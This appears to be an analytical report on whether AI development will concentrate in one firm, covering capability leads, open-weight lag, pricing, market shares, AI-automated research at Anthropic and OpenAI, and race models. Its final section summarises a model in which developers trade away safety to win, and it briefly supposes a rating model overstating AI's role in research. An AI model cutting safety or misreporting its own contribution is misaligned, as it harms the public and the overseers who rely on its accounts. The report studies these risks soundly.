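### Whether the record applies to AI

Whether leads appear to last depends on whether one starts from Google and ASML, which people remember because they lasted, or from pioneers that failed. Golder and Tellis avoided part of this problem by tracing firms that had disappeared, but they still studied only products that succeeded. Nobody has counted all the markets where a firm tried and failed to build a position like that of ASML, TSMC or Google, so these companies show little about how often such positions arise.

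A more serious objection is that no earlier technology did its own research. *Of Miracles and Moats*, from the investor's newsletter Not Boring, argues that useful technologies generally attract competitors until prices crash, but concedes that "oil does not produce its own oil". Computers came closest, since engineers use them to design better chips. That loop did not keep Intel ahead, partly because its rivals could buy fast computers and design software too. If a developer built an AI that could do research and kept it to itself, rivals would not have the same tool, and the history of chips would be a poor guide to whether they could catch up.

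The failure rates and the 12-to-52-year range are therefore unreliable forecasts for a developer whose research is largely automated. Nordhaus's 2.2 per cent is also unreliable, because innovators' shares shrink when others can copy them or invent something better. If nobody could match a developer's model, the developer's share might stay at 7 per cent or rise well above it.

The electrification result depends on the size of the improvement. An owner keeps an old plant as long as its extra running costs are lower than the cost of a new one. If a new plant costs $10 million a year in interest and depreciation and saves $4 million a year in running costs, the owner waits. If AI-designed machinery raises the saving to $15 million, the owner starts rebuilding at once, and the only delay is for permits and construction. So the record supports some delay wherever AI needs new physical equipment,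 but not a delay of decades.

Of the earlier routes to concentration, the one railways took applies best to AI, because it requires only high fixed costs, borrowed money and disappointed investors. Self-improving AI would not remove any of these, and it could make a bust more likely, since developers that expect a single winner have reason to borrow and build more than the market can support.

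## The market for AI models since 2023

GPT-4 gave OpenAI the longest technical lead any developer has had since 2023, but OpenAI lost it within a year. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led on this index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. By June 2026 the lead had changed 17 times, and the median leader after GPT-4 had led for about seven weeks.

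### Counting models and counting firms

Epoch records a change of lead whenever a new model scores higher than every earlier one, even if the same firm made the previous leader. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days in late 2024, and its successor, o1, led for another 98. Epoch counts these as two leads, although OpenAI stayed ahead for more than six months.

By Epoch's scores, OpenAI had the leading model on more than nine days out of ten between September 2024 and mid-June 2026, though the leading model itself changed often. Google took the lead twice, for about three weeks each time, with Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro that November.

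OpenAI's lead was often tiny, though. In June 2026 its best model scored 161.3 and Anthropic's scored 161.0, well within the margin of error. Epoch also recalculates old scores as it adds tests, which can change who led in the past. For example, its May 2026 data showed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro leading for two weeks in February and March, but its June data showed that the model had never led.

The table gives the June scores of a leading model from each of seven developers.

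| Developer | Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161.0 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 155.1 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 154.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.2 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.7 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | April 2026 | 148.9 |

According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, Google was about five months behind Anthropic. A month later the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came third on Artificial Analysis's separate index, behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

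The economist Brad DeLong draws a stronger conclusion from Epoch's index. He writes in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI* that AI is no longer a winner-take-all market if the top model's edge over the others has really shrunk from 26 per cent to 6 per cent. But percentage differences on this index mean little, because it has no natural zero. GPT-5.5 Pro's score is about 6 per cent higher than GLM-5.2's. If Epoch had subtracted 100 from every score, the same two models would be 16 per cent apart.

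### How far behind the followers are

The most careful estimates of lag compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers do not release the trained parameters. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated an average lag of four months for January to May 2026. For each day in that period, they took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better. To judge this, they recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations.

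This standard favors the follower. The lag rises to six months if the open-weight model's best estimate must exceed the older leader's. The average gap was 8 points, which is nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's rate of 14 points a year.

Other comparisons give lags of a similar size. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched the Artificial Analysis index score of a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test that uses photos of IKEA furniture assembly.

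Faster progress at the frontier has not put followers much further behind in time. Epoch AI earlier estimated that open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The frontier has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason this way. Reasoning was one of the most important advances of these years, yet DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, only four months after OpenAI's first. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and science, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026).

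These lags are all based on published scores, and the real gaps in capability may be longer. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, could also make public scores overstate a model's ability. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect some 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The accusations remain contested.

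Taboga explains why a model trained to imitate another's answers could do well on short tests and badly on long tasks. Suppose that at each step it has a small probability ε of departing from what the original model would do. Over T steps, the probability of at least one departure is

1 − (1 − ε)^T

If an imitator has a 0.1 per cent chance of departing from the behaviour it copies at each step, the chance that it departs at least once is about 10 per cent for a task of 100 steps and 63 per cent for a task of 1,000. After a departure, the imitator is in a situation its training did not cover. A model trained by trial and error has learned during training to recover from its own mistakes. A follower can add this kind of training, but must then do more of the work itself.

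Public scores also leave out models that developers have not released. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January, uses it internally, and releases it in June. A rival finishes an equally good model in August and releases it immediately. The rival appears to be two months behind but is actually seven months behind. If the rival had also held its model back for five months, the public lag would be seven months too. Some commentators suspect that American developers keep finished models in reserve, partly because Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 within days of Kimi K3. Taboga says no public evidence confirms this.

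### Prices at the frontier and behind it

Developers charge business customers by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of matching the best performance available in 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold by late 2025. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimates a 600-fold fall in prices, and Epoch AI found a fall of at least tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. The estimates vary with the period and the tasks, but none suggests that a developer can keep charging the same price for the same performance.

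Even so, the average price customers paid per token hardly changed, because they kept moving to better models. The best performance is still expensive, as Taboga's figures for July 2026 show. The third column gives the cost of running all the tests in the Artificial Analysis index.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Cost of running the tests | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
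| Claude Fable 5 | $50.00 | $5,631 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25.00 | $3,753 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30.00 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | $15.00 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | $712 | 177 |
| Grok 4.5 | $6.00 | $640 | 52 |

In June, Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on this index and GLM-5.2 scored 51, so buyers who wanted the extra nine points paid eight times as much for the same work.

The price of a token can be a poor guide to the price of a task. Kimi K3 costs half as much per output token as GPT-5.6 Sol, but running the tests on it cost only 29 per cent less. Kimi K3 used about 130 million output tokens, roughly twice the median for other models. Reasoning models in general use many tokens on intermediate steps. If the price per token halves but a task takes four times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much.

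Much of the price of a top model is probably margin. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* finds that a single developer can charge 200 times as much per token for its most expensive model as for its cheapest, a spread about ten times wider than the difference in costs would explain. A technical lead of a few months evidently lets a developer charge a higher margin while the lead lasts.

*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that open-weight models limit closed developers' margins even when nobody switches to them, because customers can bargain for a discount by threatening to leave. A closed developer could therefore have nearly all the customers and still be unable to charge monopoly prices.

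### Shares, revenue and entry

OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests from software to hundreds of models, publishes some of the most detailed data on model usage. According to Taboga, the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 64 per cent of its tokens in January 2025, 62 per cent a year later, and 23 per cent in July 2026. Use of these models still grew nearly fortyfold over those 18 months, because total usage grew about 110-fold.

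In mid-2025, closed models on OpenRouter cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, while open models cost $0.23. At those prices, the four developers would receive about 71 per cent of revenue from 23 per cent of tokens. In January 2025 they would have received about 93 per cent of revenue at the same prices, so their share of revenue would have fallen much less than their share of tokens.

OpenRouter also covers only part of the market. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, notes that OpenRouter has no data on people who use ChatGPT directly, and that much of its traffic comes from programming tools and apps for chatting with fictional characters. OpenAI had a clearer lead among consumers. In November 2025, according to Mint, 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, while Google's Gemini had 650 million users a month. The real gap was larger than these figures suggest, because a monthly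 count includes people who don't use the product every week.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000. The index for the sale of model output fell from 4,558 to 2,086, or from the equivalent of about two equal firms to about five. The paper concludes that the market is correcting itself and that antitrust action is less urgent. That conclusion seems premature, since shares on OpenRouter changed more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

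Revenue is far more concentrated than capability. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August 2026. According to Taboga, Moonshot's was about $300 million in June, less than a two-hundredth as much. Moonshot had not then released Kimi K3, which Cloutier and colleagues consider capable of many of the coding tasks that have made Anthropic so much money. Moonshot's revenue over the next year will be a good test of whether customers pay mainly for the model or for the services around it.

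There is less public evidence about profits. Mint described the developers in late 2025 as burning cash to keep prices low. According to the economist Noah Smith's Noahpinion essay *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*, Anthropic had probably overtaken OpenAI in revenue by April 2026, or soon would. Smith also cites a report that Anthropic's computing costs were much lower than OpenAI's, so it would probably become profitable first. A large part of the industry's spending goes to Nvidia, whose quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026.

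New firms have entered quickly, though mostly behind the frontier. Demirer and colleagues report that during 2025 the number of organisations with models on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85, and the number of companies running models for customers rose from 27 to 90. Most of the new developers specialised in open models, while the number of closed developers stayed about the same. A company that hosts another developer's open model needs computers but doesn't have to train a model itself. These figures are what one would expect if the high fixed cost of training keeps firms from competing at the frontier but not in the rest of the market.

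### How customers choose and switch

A successful new model rarely takes its users from a rival. Fradkin examined daily usage around three releases in early 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped, but usage of comparable models from OpenAI and DeepSeek did not visibly change. Usage of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew fast without an obvious fall in usage of other models. The same was true of later releases such as Claude Opus 4.5, according to MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*.

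This could mean that customers are loyal, or only that the market is growing too fast for losses to show. If total usage doubles and a developer keeps every customer but wins no new ones, its usage stays level while its share halves. Similarly, the four American developers' usage on OpenRouter grew while their share fell sharply.

Many applications use several developers' models. Fradkin found that two popular coding tools, Cline and Roo Code, sent requests to Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models. Firms rely more on a single model. Demirer and colleagues, whose data also covered Microsoft's cloud service, found that the share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25 to 50 per cent between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of these firms still sent over 90 per cent of their requests to one model. They seem to try out other models more than they divide their work among several.

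Price has had a limited effect on which models customers choose. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a provider that cuts its price by 10 per cent gains only slightly more than 10 per cent in usage, so its revenue barely rises. Open models were about 90 per cent cheaper than closed ones of similar measured ability, yet had less than 30 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens throughout 2025. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, suggests that customers use closed models for their most valuable work and open ones for large volumes of less valuable work.

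Customers can switch when the saving is large enough. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. The American developers' token share fell in 2026, which suggests that other customers switched too.

Taboga thinks the firms most exposed to a new rival are those that sell a model and little else. After the release of Kimi K3, shares in Z.ai's parent company, Zhipu, fell by 35 per cent and those of MiniMax by 17 per cent, while futures linked to OpenAI and Anthropic fell by 5 and 2 per cent. These movements are rough evidence, since the same three days brought company earnings and renewed conflict between the United States and Iran, and few people trade the futures. Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, also lacked resources beyond its model, and within days it had to pause new subscriptions because it didn't have the computing capacity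 to serve everyone who wanted to use it.

### Two forecasts from the same market

The economist Jason Furman does not expect a winner. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Who'll win AI race?* (September 2026), he said that AI has no finish line, that its network effects are much weaker than in earlier internet markets, and that customers can switch fairly easily. He thinks developers' valuations and spending make sense only if the market turns out to be winner-take-most, which he considers far from certain.

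Furman compares AI developers to carmakers that keep raising their top speed. Racing drivers need the fastest car, but most people gain nothing from a top speed above 100 miles an hour. Demirer and colleagues have some evidence for this. When they ranked tokens by the ability of the model that produced them, even the models at the 90th percentile were well below the best available. Programmers mostly used models close to the frontier, but people who wanted translation or role-play used much weaker ones.

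In December 2025, Smith wondered whether AI would become an important business with thin margins, like airlines or solar power. By April 2026, coding agents, which write and test whole programs by themselves, had changed his mind. They brought in a great deal of revenue, and Meta and xAI no longer seemed able to keep up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Epoch's scores two months later fit his description fairly well, though Kimi K3 fits it less well. Smith had also warned that fast followers could catch up if progress slowed.

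Smith's main argument concerns cybersecurity. If attackers use a very capable model to find weaknesses in a bank's software, the bank needs a model at least as good to find them first. Neither side can settle for a weaker model, however capable it is. He expects the same pressure in other contests, such as lawsuits, financial trading and fraud prevention.

Furman agrees that the best model matters in cybersecurity and espionage, so the two disagree mainly about how much of the market needs it. If a tenth of customers need the best model and each pays five times as much as other customers, they provide 36 per cent of revenue. If a quarter need it, at the same prices, they provide 63 per cent, and the rest of the market matters less to a developer's profits.

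Demand for the best model can support more than one seller. OpenAI and Anthropic were practically tied in June 2026, and a bank worried about hackers might well pay for both companies' models, since each could find flaws that the other missed. Smith's argument better supports a market with two or three very profitable developers than a market with only one.

### Restricted access and supply cut-offs

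Developers have begun to withhold some models and capabilities from the general public. Anthropic delayed the general release of Claude Mythos in the spring of 2026 because it was so good at finding ways to break into software. The company first gave a preview version to selected partners through Project Glasswing so that they could fix weaknesses before attackers found them. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September but limited its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

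These restrictions have a plausible safety purpose, but they also affect competition. A bank in the programme can fix its software months before a bank outside it. If the restrictions are only about safety, they should end once the main weaknesses have been repaired. If they continue longer, or if the developer starts selling security services based on the withheld model, a commercial motive becomes more likely. So far the restrictions do not cover every frontier model, since Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale in June.

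Imitation also limits how long a restriction can work. If open-weight models are four to six months behind in hacking as well, defenders have about that long before anyone can download a similar model. A much longer lag in hacking would suggest that withholding a model protects a lead.

The dispute over Cursor, a popular coding tool, is more clearly commercial. In August 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI said it intended to end Cursor's access to its models. The acquisition gave xAI records of how programmers work with AI, according to Taboga, and OpenAI would have been supplying a competitor's product. A coding tool can cope with losing one supplier while others still sell to it. If Anthropic and Google made the same decision, Cursor would have to rely on xAI's models and open-weight ones.

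An independent application can offer its users whichever model is best, but it loses some of that freedom when a model developer buys it. If developers bought most of the popular applications and offered only their own models in them, customers would have to change applications to change models. Several firms would survive, but switching would be much harder than Furman describes.

Large investments have so far done more to keep rivals in business than to eliminate them. In November 2025, Nvidia and Microsoft pledged $15 billion to Anthropic, which agreed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud service, according to Mint. Microsoft was already a major backer of OpenAI, and Amazon has also invested in both developers. A cloud company that owns part of two competing developers has little reason to want either to fail, but it may also not want a price war between them.

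### If AI becomes much more capable

The market since 2023 provides strong evidence that a clear lead need not be permanent. GPT-4 was ahead for almost a year, and its developer had the best-known product in the industry, but several rivals still caught up. This is much weaker evidence about a developer whose AI does most of its research, because no developer was in that position when GPT-4 lost its lead.

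Faster progress would also leave a follower further behind in capability for the same lag in months. At 14 points a year, a follower four months behind is about 5 points behind, but at four times that pace it would be about 19 points behind. That is the gap between o1, released in December 2024, and GPT-5.5 Pro, released 16 months later. Customers with demanding work might then all buy from the leader, since few would choose a model that far behind.

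Some of today's rivalry may also come from a shortage of computing power. In mid-2026, demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Even a company with the best model leaves business for its rivals if it cannot serve every customer. With enough data centres, it might win much of that business, and the market could become more concentrated even if its technical lead stayed the same.

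A developer that pulled far ahead would have good reasons to keep its best model internal. Epoch's index would then show only the models the developer chose to sell, so competition could look as close as it did in 2026 while the real gap grew.

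## What AI has added so far to research and production

Public test scores are weak evidence of how much AI speeds up its developer's own research, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began to publish figures on what AI does inside their companies.

### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no role, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic describes Claude as leading, Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

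Claude led 26 per cent of the work Anthropic measured in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Nearly all of the increase came after March, when the share was still 1 per cent, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of the work, but was not fully autonomous in any area measured.

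Anthropic built the index by having its own models rate Slack messages and other internal documents. A model that overrated AI's part in a project would inflate the result, and outsiders cannot repeat the ratings without the documents. The independent evaluators whom Anthropic plans to place inside the company might be able to, because they will get access comparable to that of employees, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

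Even an accurate rating would measure who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. Suppose people do 100 tasks a week and agents then add 35 routine checks that nobody would have paid a person to make. AI would then lead 26 per cent of the 135 tasks without saving anyone any time.

OpenAI announced that same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, whereas before June they had run for less time in total than people worked. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers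 they could replace. For example, four agents that each spend a workday trying different fixes for the same bug add four workdays to the total but produce at most one fix.

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The results leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes, so they may not represent research whose success is hard to judge. Very little of what the agents wrote was still high-level planning. "Intern" seems a fair description because people still choose the projects and often have to help.

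There is little evidence from sources other than the developers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked for traces of AI authorship in public pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for approval) from 224 organisations that work on AI. The share of pull requests with such traces rose from zero in early 2024 to 17 per cent by the end of the study. The true share of pull requests containing AI-written code is higher, because such code often leaves no trace. The study cannot show what happens in frontier developers' private code, but it suggests that AI assistance has spread well beyond two companies.

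### From more code to faster research

Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But in September, the company reported no sustained doubling of its progress that it could attribute to AI.

The two results are compatible, because speeding up one part of a process leaves the other parts as slow as before. If Claude completed its 26 per cent of the work instantly and nothing else changed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the overall pace, the other 74 per cent would also have to go about one and a half times as fast. These figures treat the index as a measure of working time, which it may not be. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the constraint inside Anthropic. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their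 effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and thinks computing power may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease.

A speed-up smaller than a doubling could still matter a great deal to rivals. A developer that worked 50 per cent faster with AI would make 18 months of progress in a year, so it would gain six months every year on a competitor without the same help.

Researchers' own estimates of the benefit are much higher. Anthropic's staff estimated a productivity gain of about fourfold in a survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. In a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. People find it hard to judge their own productivity. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report, and concluded that the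 survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

Cunningham and colleagues also used the fourfold figure to estimate how much AI now adds to research productivity. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit from AI in engineering. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of about 9 per cent per point. Their threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is 15 per cent per point, which would have made researchers more than nine times as productive over the same 16 points.

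Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, each point added only about 4 per cent.

The threshold is just as uncertain. It is based on the assumption that AI algorithms become three times as efficient every year and that research effort also triples. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate in which efficiency rises tenfold a year. Using that estimate and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, below their estimate of AI's current effect. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months. On balance, the feedback is probably still too weak to sustain itself, especially if staff exaggerate their gains, but this conclusion is less certain than the gap between 9 and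 15 suggests.

There is better evidence that the feedback is getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test 15 months later. However, choosing between research options and reproducing known results are both narrower tasks than deciding what to study. Recent models still fail most complex debugging problems, though they generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem.

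### When every developer speeds up

Suppose two developers are 2 points apart on the Epoch index, and each would gain 14 points a year without further help from AI. If AI doubles both rates from the same day, the developers are still 2 points apart a year later. If AI doubles only the leader's rate, the gap grows to 16 points in a year. If AI speeds up the leader by 30 per cent and the follower by 20 per cent, the gap grows by 1.4 points a year.

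A developer's margin therefore depends on how much more AI helps it than it helps its rivals. The published figures do not show this difference, because Anthropic reports shares of work while OpenAI reports agents' running time. Test scores so far do not suggest that either company has pulled far ahead of the other. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Astra was ahead in mathematics, and Fable 5.1 was ahead in software engineering.

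These scores may be too early to show a difference. In March, Claude led almost none of Anthropic's research, and by then much of the work behind a model released in September was probably done. Any advantage from the summer's automation would appear in later models.

Other developers can also buy much of the same help. According to Anthropic, the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a code-sharing site, has more than doubled since late 2025. OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day in August, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. A rival with 1,000 researchers could match this for about $150 million a year, which a well-funded developer can afford. But the top tenth of OpenAI's research staff by usage each used more than $7,000 a day. If keeping up required that much per researcher, the same rival would need at least $1.75 billion a year, and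 some followers would drop out.

Competitors cannot buy access to a model that its developer has not released. If Anthropic's researchers use a much better model than its customers do, Anthropic keeps part of its speed-up to itself until it releases that model or a competitor builds one as good.

### From code to finished software

Programming is the best place to look for early effects on production, because AI is good at it and companies keep detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within 12 months. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among developers active in at least three months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025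 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the starting level.

AI may not have caused all of this. To isolate its effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. They found a gain of 1.46 times. Output jumped when developers started using AI and kept rising as they used it more.

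This estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. A developer with a busy month ahead might use AI more, but would have submitted more code anyway. Two stricter methods, which compare users only with colleagues who had not yet started, gave gains of about 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

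The company was also unusually favourable for AI, with no limit on what developers could spend on the tools, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for the industry. Developers there gained 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022 but only about 12 per cent in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. A bank whose systems date from the 1980s might gain even less.

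The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, and developers did not appear to have inflated it by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. But the number of people reviewing pull requests rose only 1.5-fold. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that got an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The company had partly removed the review bottleneck by asking people to check less. This seems to have worked so far, although the study's quality measures would not capture outages or hard-to-maintain code.

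Pull requests are an intermediate product, and the gain from AI is smaller at later stages. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, without a matching rise in downloads. If both percentages applied to the same programmers, those programmers would be doing more than twice as much coding per release as before. Some of the extra coding may have made releases larger or better, which a count of releases would miss, and new products take time to find users. Still, the result is what one would expect if extra programming were a poor substitute for testing, design and finding customers.

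A developer whose model writes code much faster than its rivals' may therefore give its customers only a small advantage in finished products.

### From adoption to profit

The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to a Census Bureau survey that asked the same question throughout. The survey counts a firm that uses AI for one task the same as a firm that uses it for everything, so it would miss a large increase in use by firms that already use AI.

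McKinsey's August 2026 survey found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect from AI on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. That flat figure could hide growth, since a company whose gain rose from 1 to 10 per cent of profit would be counted the same way in both years. Profits may also understate AI's benefits. If every accountancy firm uses AI to cut its costs and then has to cut its fees, clients gain but the firms' profits don't change.

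Executives reported even less effect when asked directly about productivity. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, those surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years. Executives may not notice small gains spread over many employees, and their forecasts are little better as evidence than researchers' estimates of their own speed.

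Business surveys also leave out what people gain from AI in their own time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran online experiments to find out how much people would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots, and estimated that the benefit to users was substantially larger than the developers' revenue.

None of these surveys separates one developer's customers from another's. Even a sharp rise in productivity would help one developer win only if its customers gained much more than its rivals' customers did, or if it kept much more of the benefit.

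### Evidence of weaker bottlenecks or a private lead

If bottlenecks in software are easing, releases and downloads should start to grow as fast as coding activity, and developers' productivity should rise as much when they work on old code as on new. In other industries, the evidence would be the same firms producing more with the same staff and equipment. A rise in adoption alone would not be enough evidence, because a firm can pay for AI without reorganising its work around it.

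In AI research, people would have to intervene less often in long tasks, and agents would have to take over more of the planning. The most useful measure would be how much each new model raises research productivity. Cunningham and colleagues would like developers to measure this with randomised trials. A developer could give some teams its newest model and others the previous one, then compare how much progress they made with equal computing power. This matters because OpenAI's researchers are running more experiments than ever, but they also have far more computers than in 2025.

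Cunningham and colleagues also ask developers to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they split research spending between staff, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. If several developers did, outsiders could begin to compare the strength of their feedback loops.

To tell whether one loop is outrunning the others, outsiders would also need to know when each developer's internal models reached the same milestones. If Anthropic's lead over OpenAI grew from two months at one milestone to four at the next and eight at the one after that, its loop would be outrunning OpenAI's. A lead that stayed at two months would mean that OpenAI was still making the same progress two months later, and a shrinking lead would mean that the two companies probably shared the speed-up.

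## Models of how the prize affects speed and caution

Suppose two firms compete for a prize, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. A firm that spends 30 while its rival spends 10 has a three in four chance of winning. Neither firm's spending is refunded. In equilibrium, where neither firm can gain by changing its own spending, each spends a quarter of the difference between first and second prize. If the winner gets 100 and the loser nothing, each firm spends 25. If the winner gets 60 and the loser 40, each spends 5.

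The quarter comes from comparing the benefit of spending one more unit with its cost. If a firm spends x and its rival spends y, another unit raises the firm's chance of winning by y/(x + y)². The firm keeps spending until that increase, multiplied by the gap between the prizes, equals the unit's cost of 1. When x and y are equal, this gives x = gap/4.

The prizes add up to 100 whether the winner takes everything or the split is 60 to 40, so only the gap between the winner's and loser's prizes changes how much effort the firms make. Each firm still wins half the time, as it would if both had spent only 1. After subtracting what it spends, a firm is left with an average of 25 when the winner takes everything and 45 under the 60 to 40 split.

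Firms respond to the prizes they expect, which may not be the real ones. If the true split is 60 to 40 but both firms believe the winner will take everything, each spends 25 and is left with 25. If only one firm believes this and its rival knows it, the believer spends about 14 and the rival about 3. The rival spends less than its usual 5 because it is now unlikely to win. One firm's mistaken belief raises total effort from 10 to about 17, but all the increase comes from that firm.

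Economists first studied contests like this to understand patents. In Glenn Loury's 1979 model, each firm decides once how much to invest, and the first to make the discovery gets the whole reward. Each firm ignores what its success would cost the others, so it tends to invest too much. Christopher Harris and John Vickers (1987) let firms watch each other's progress and adjust. The leader then tries harder than the follower, and both try hardest when they are close together. Firms in these models waste money, but their research creates no common danger, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*.

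### Cutting safety to get ahead

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, adds the risk that the winner's AI causes a disaster. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster, so a team that wins with s = 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing one.

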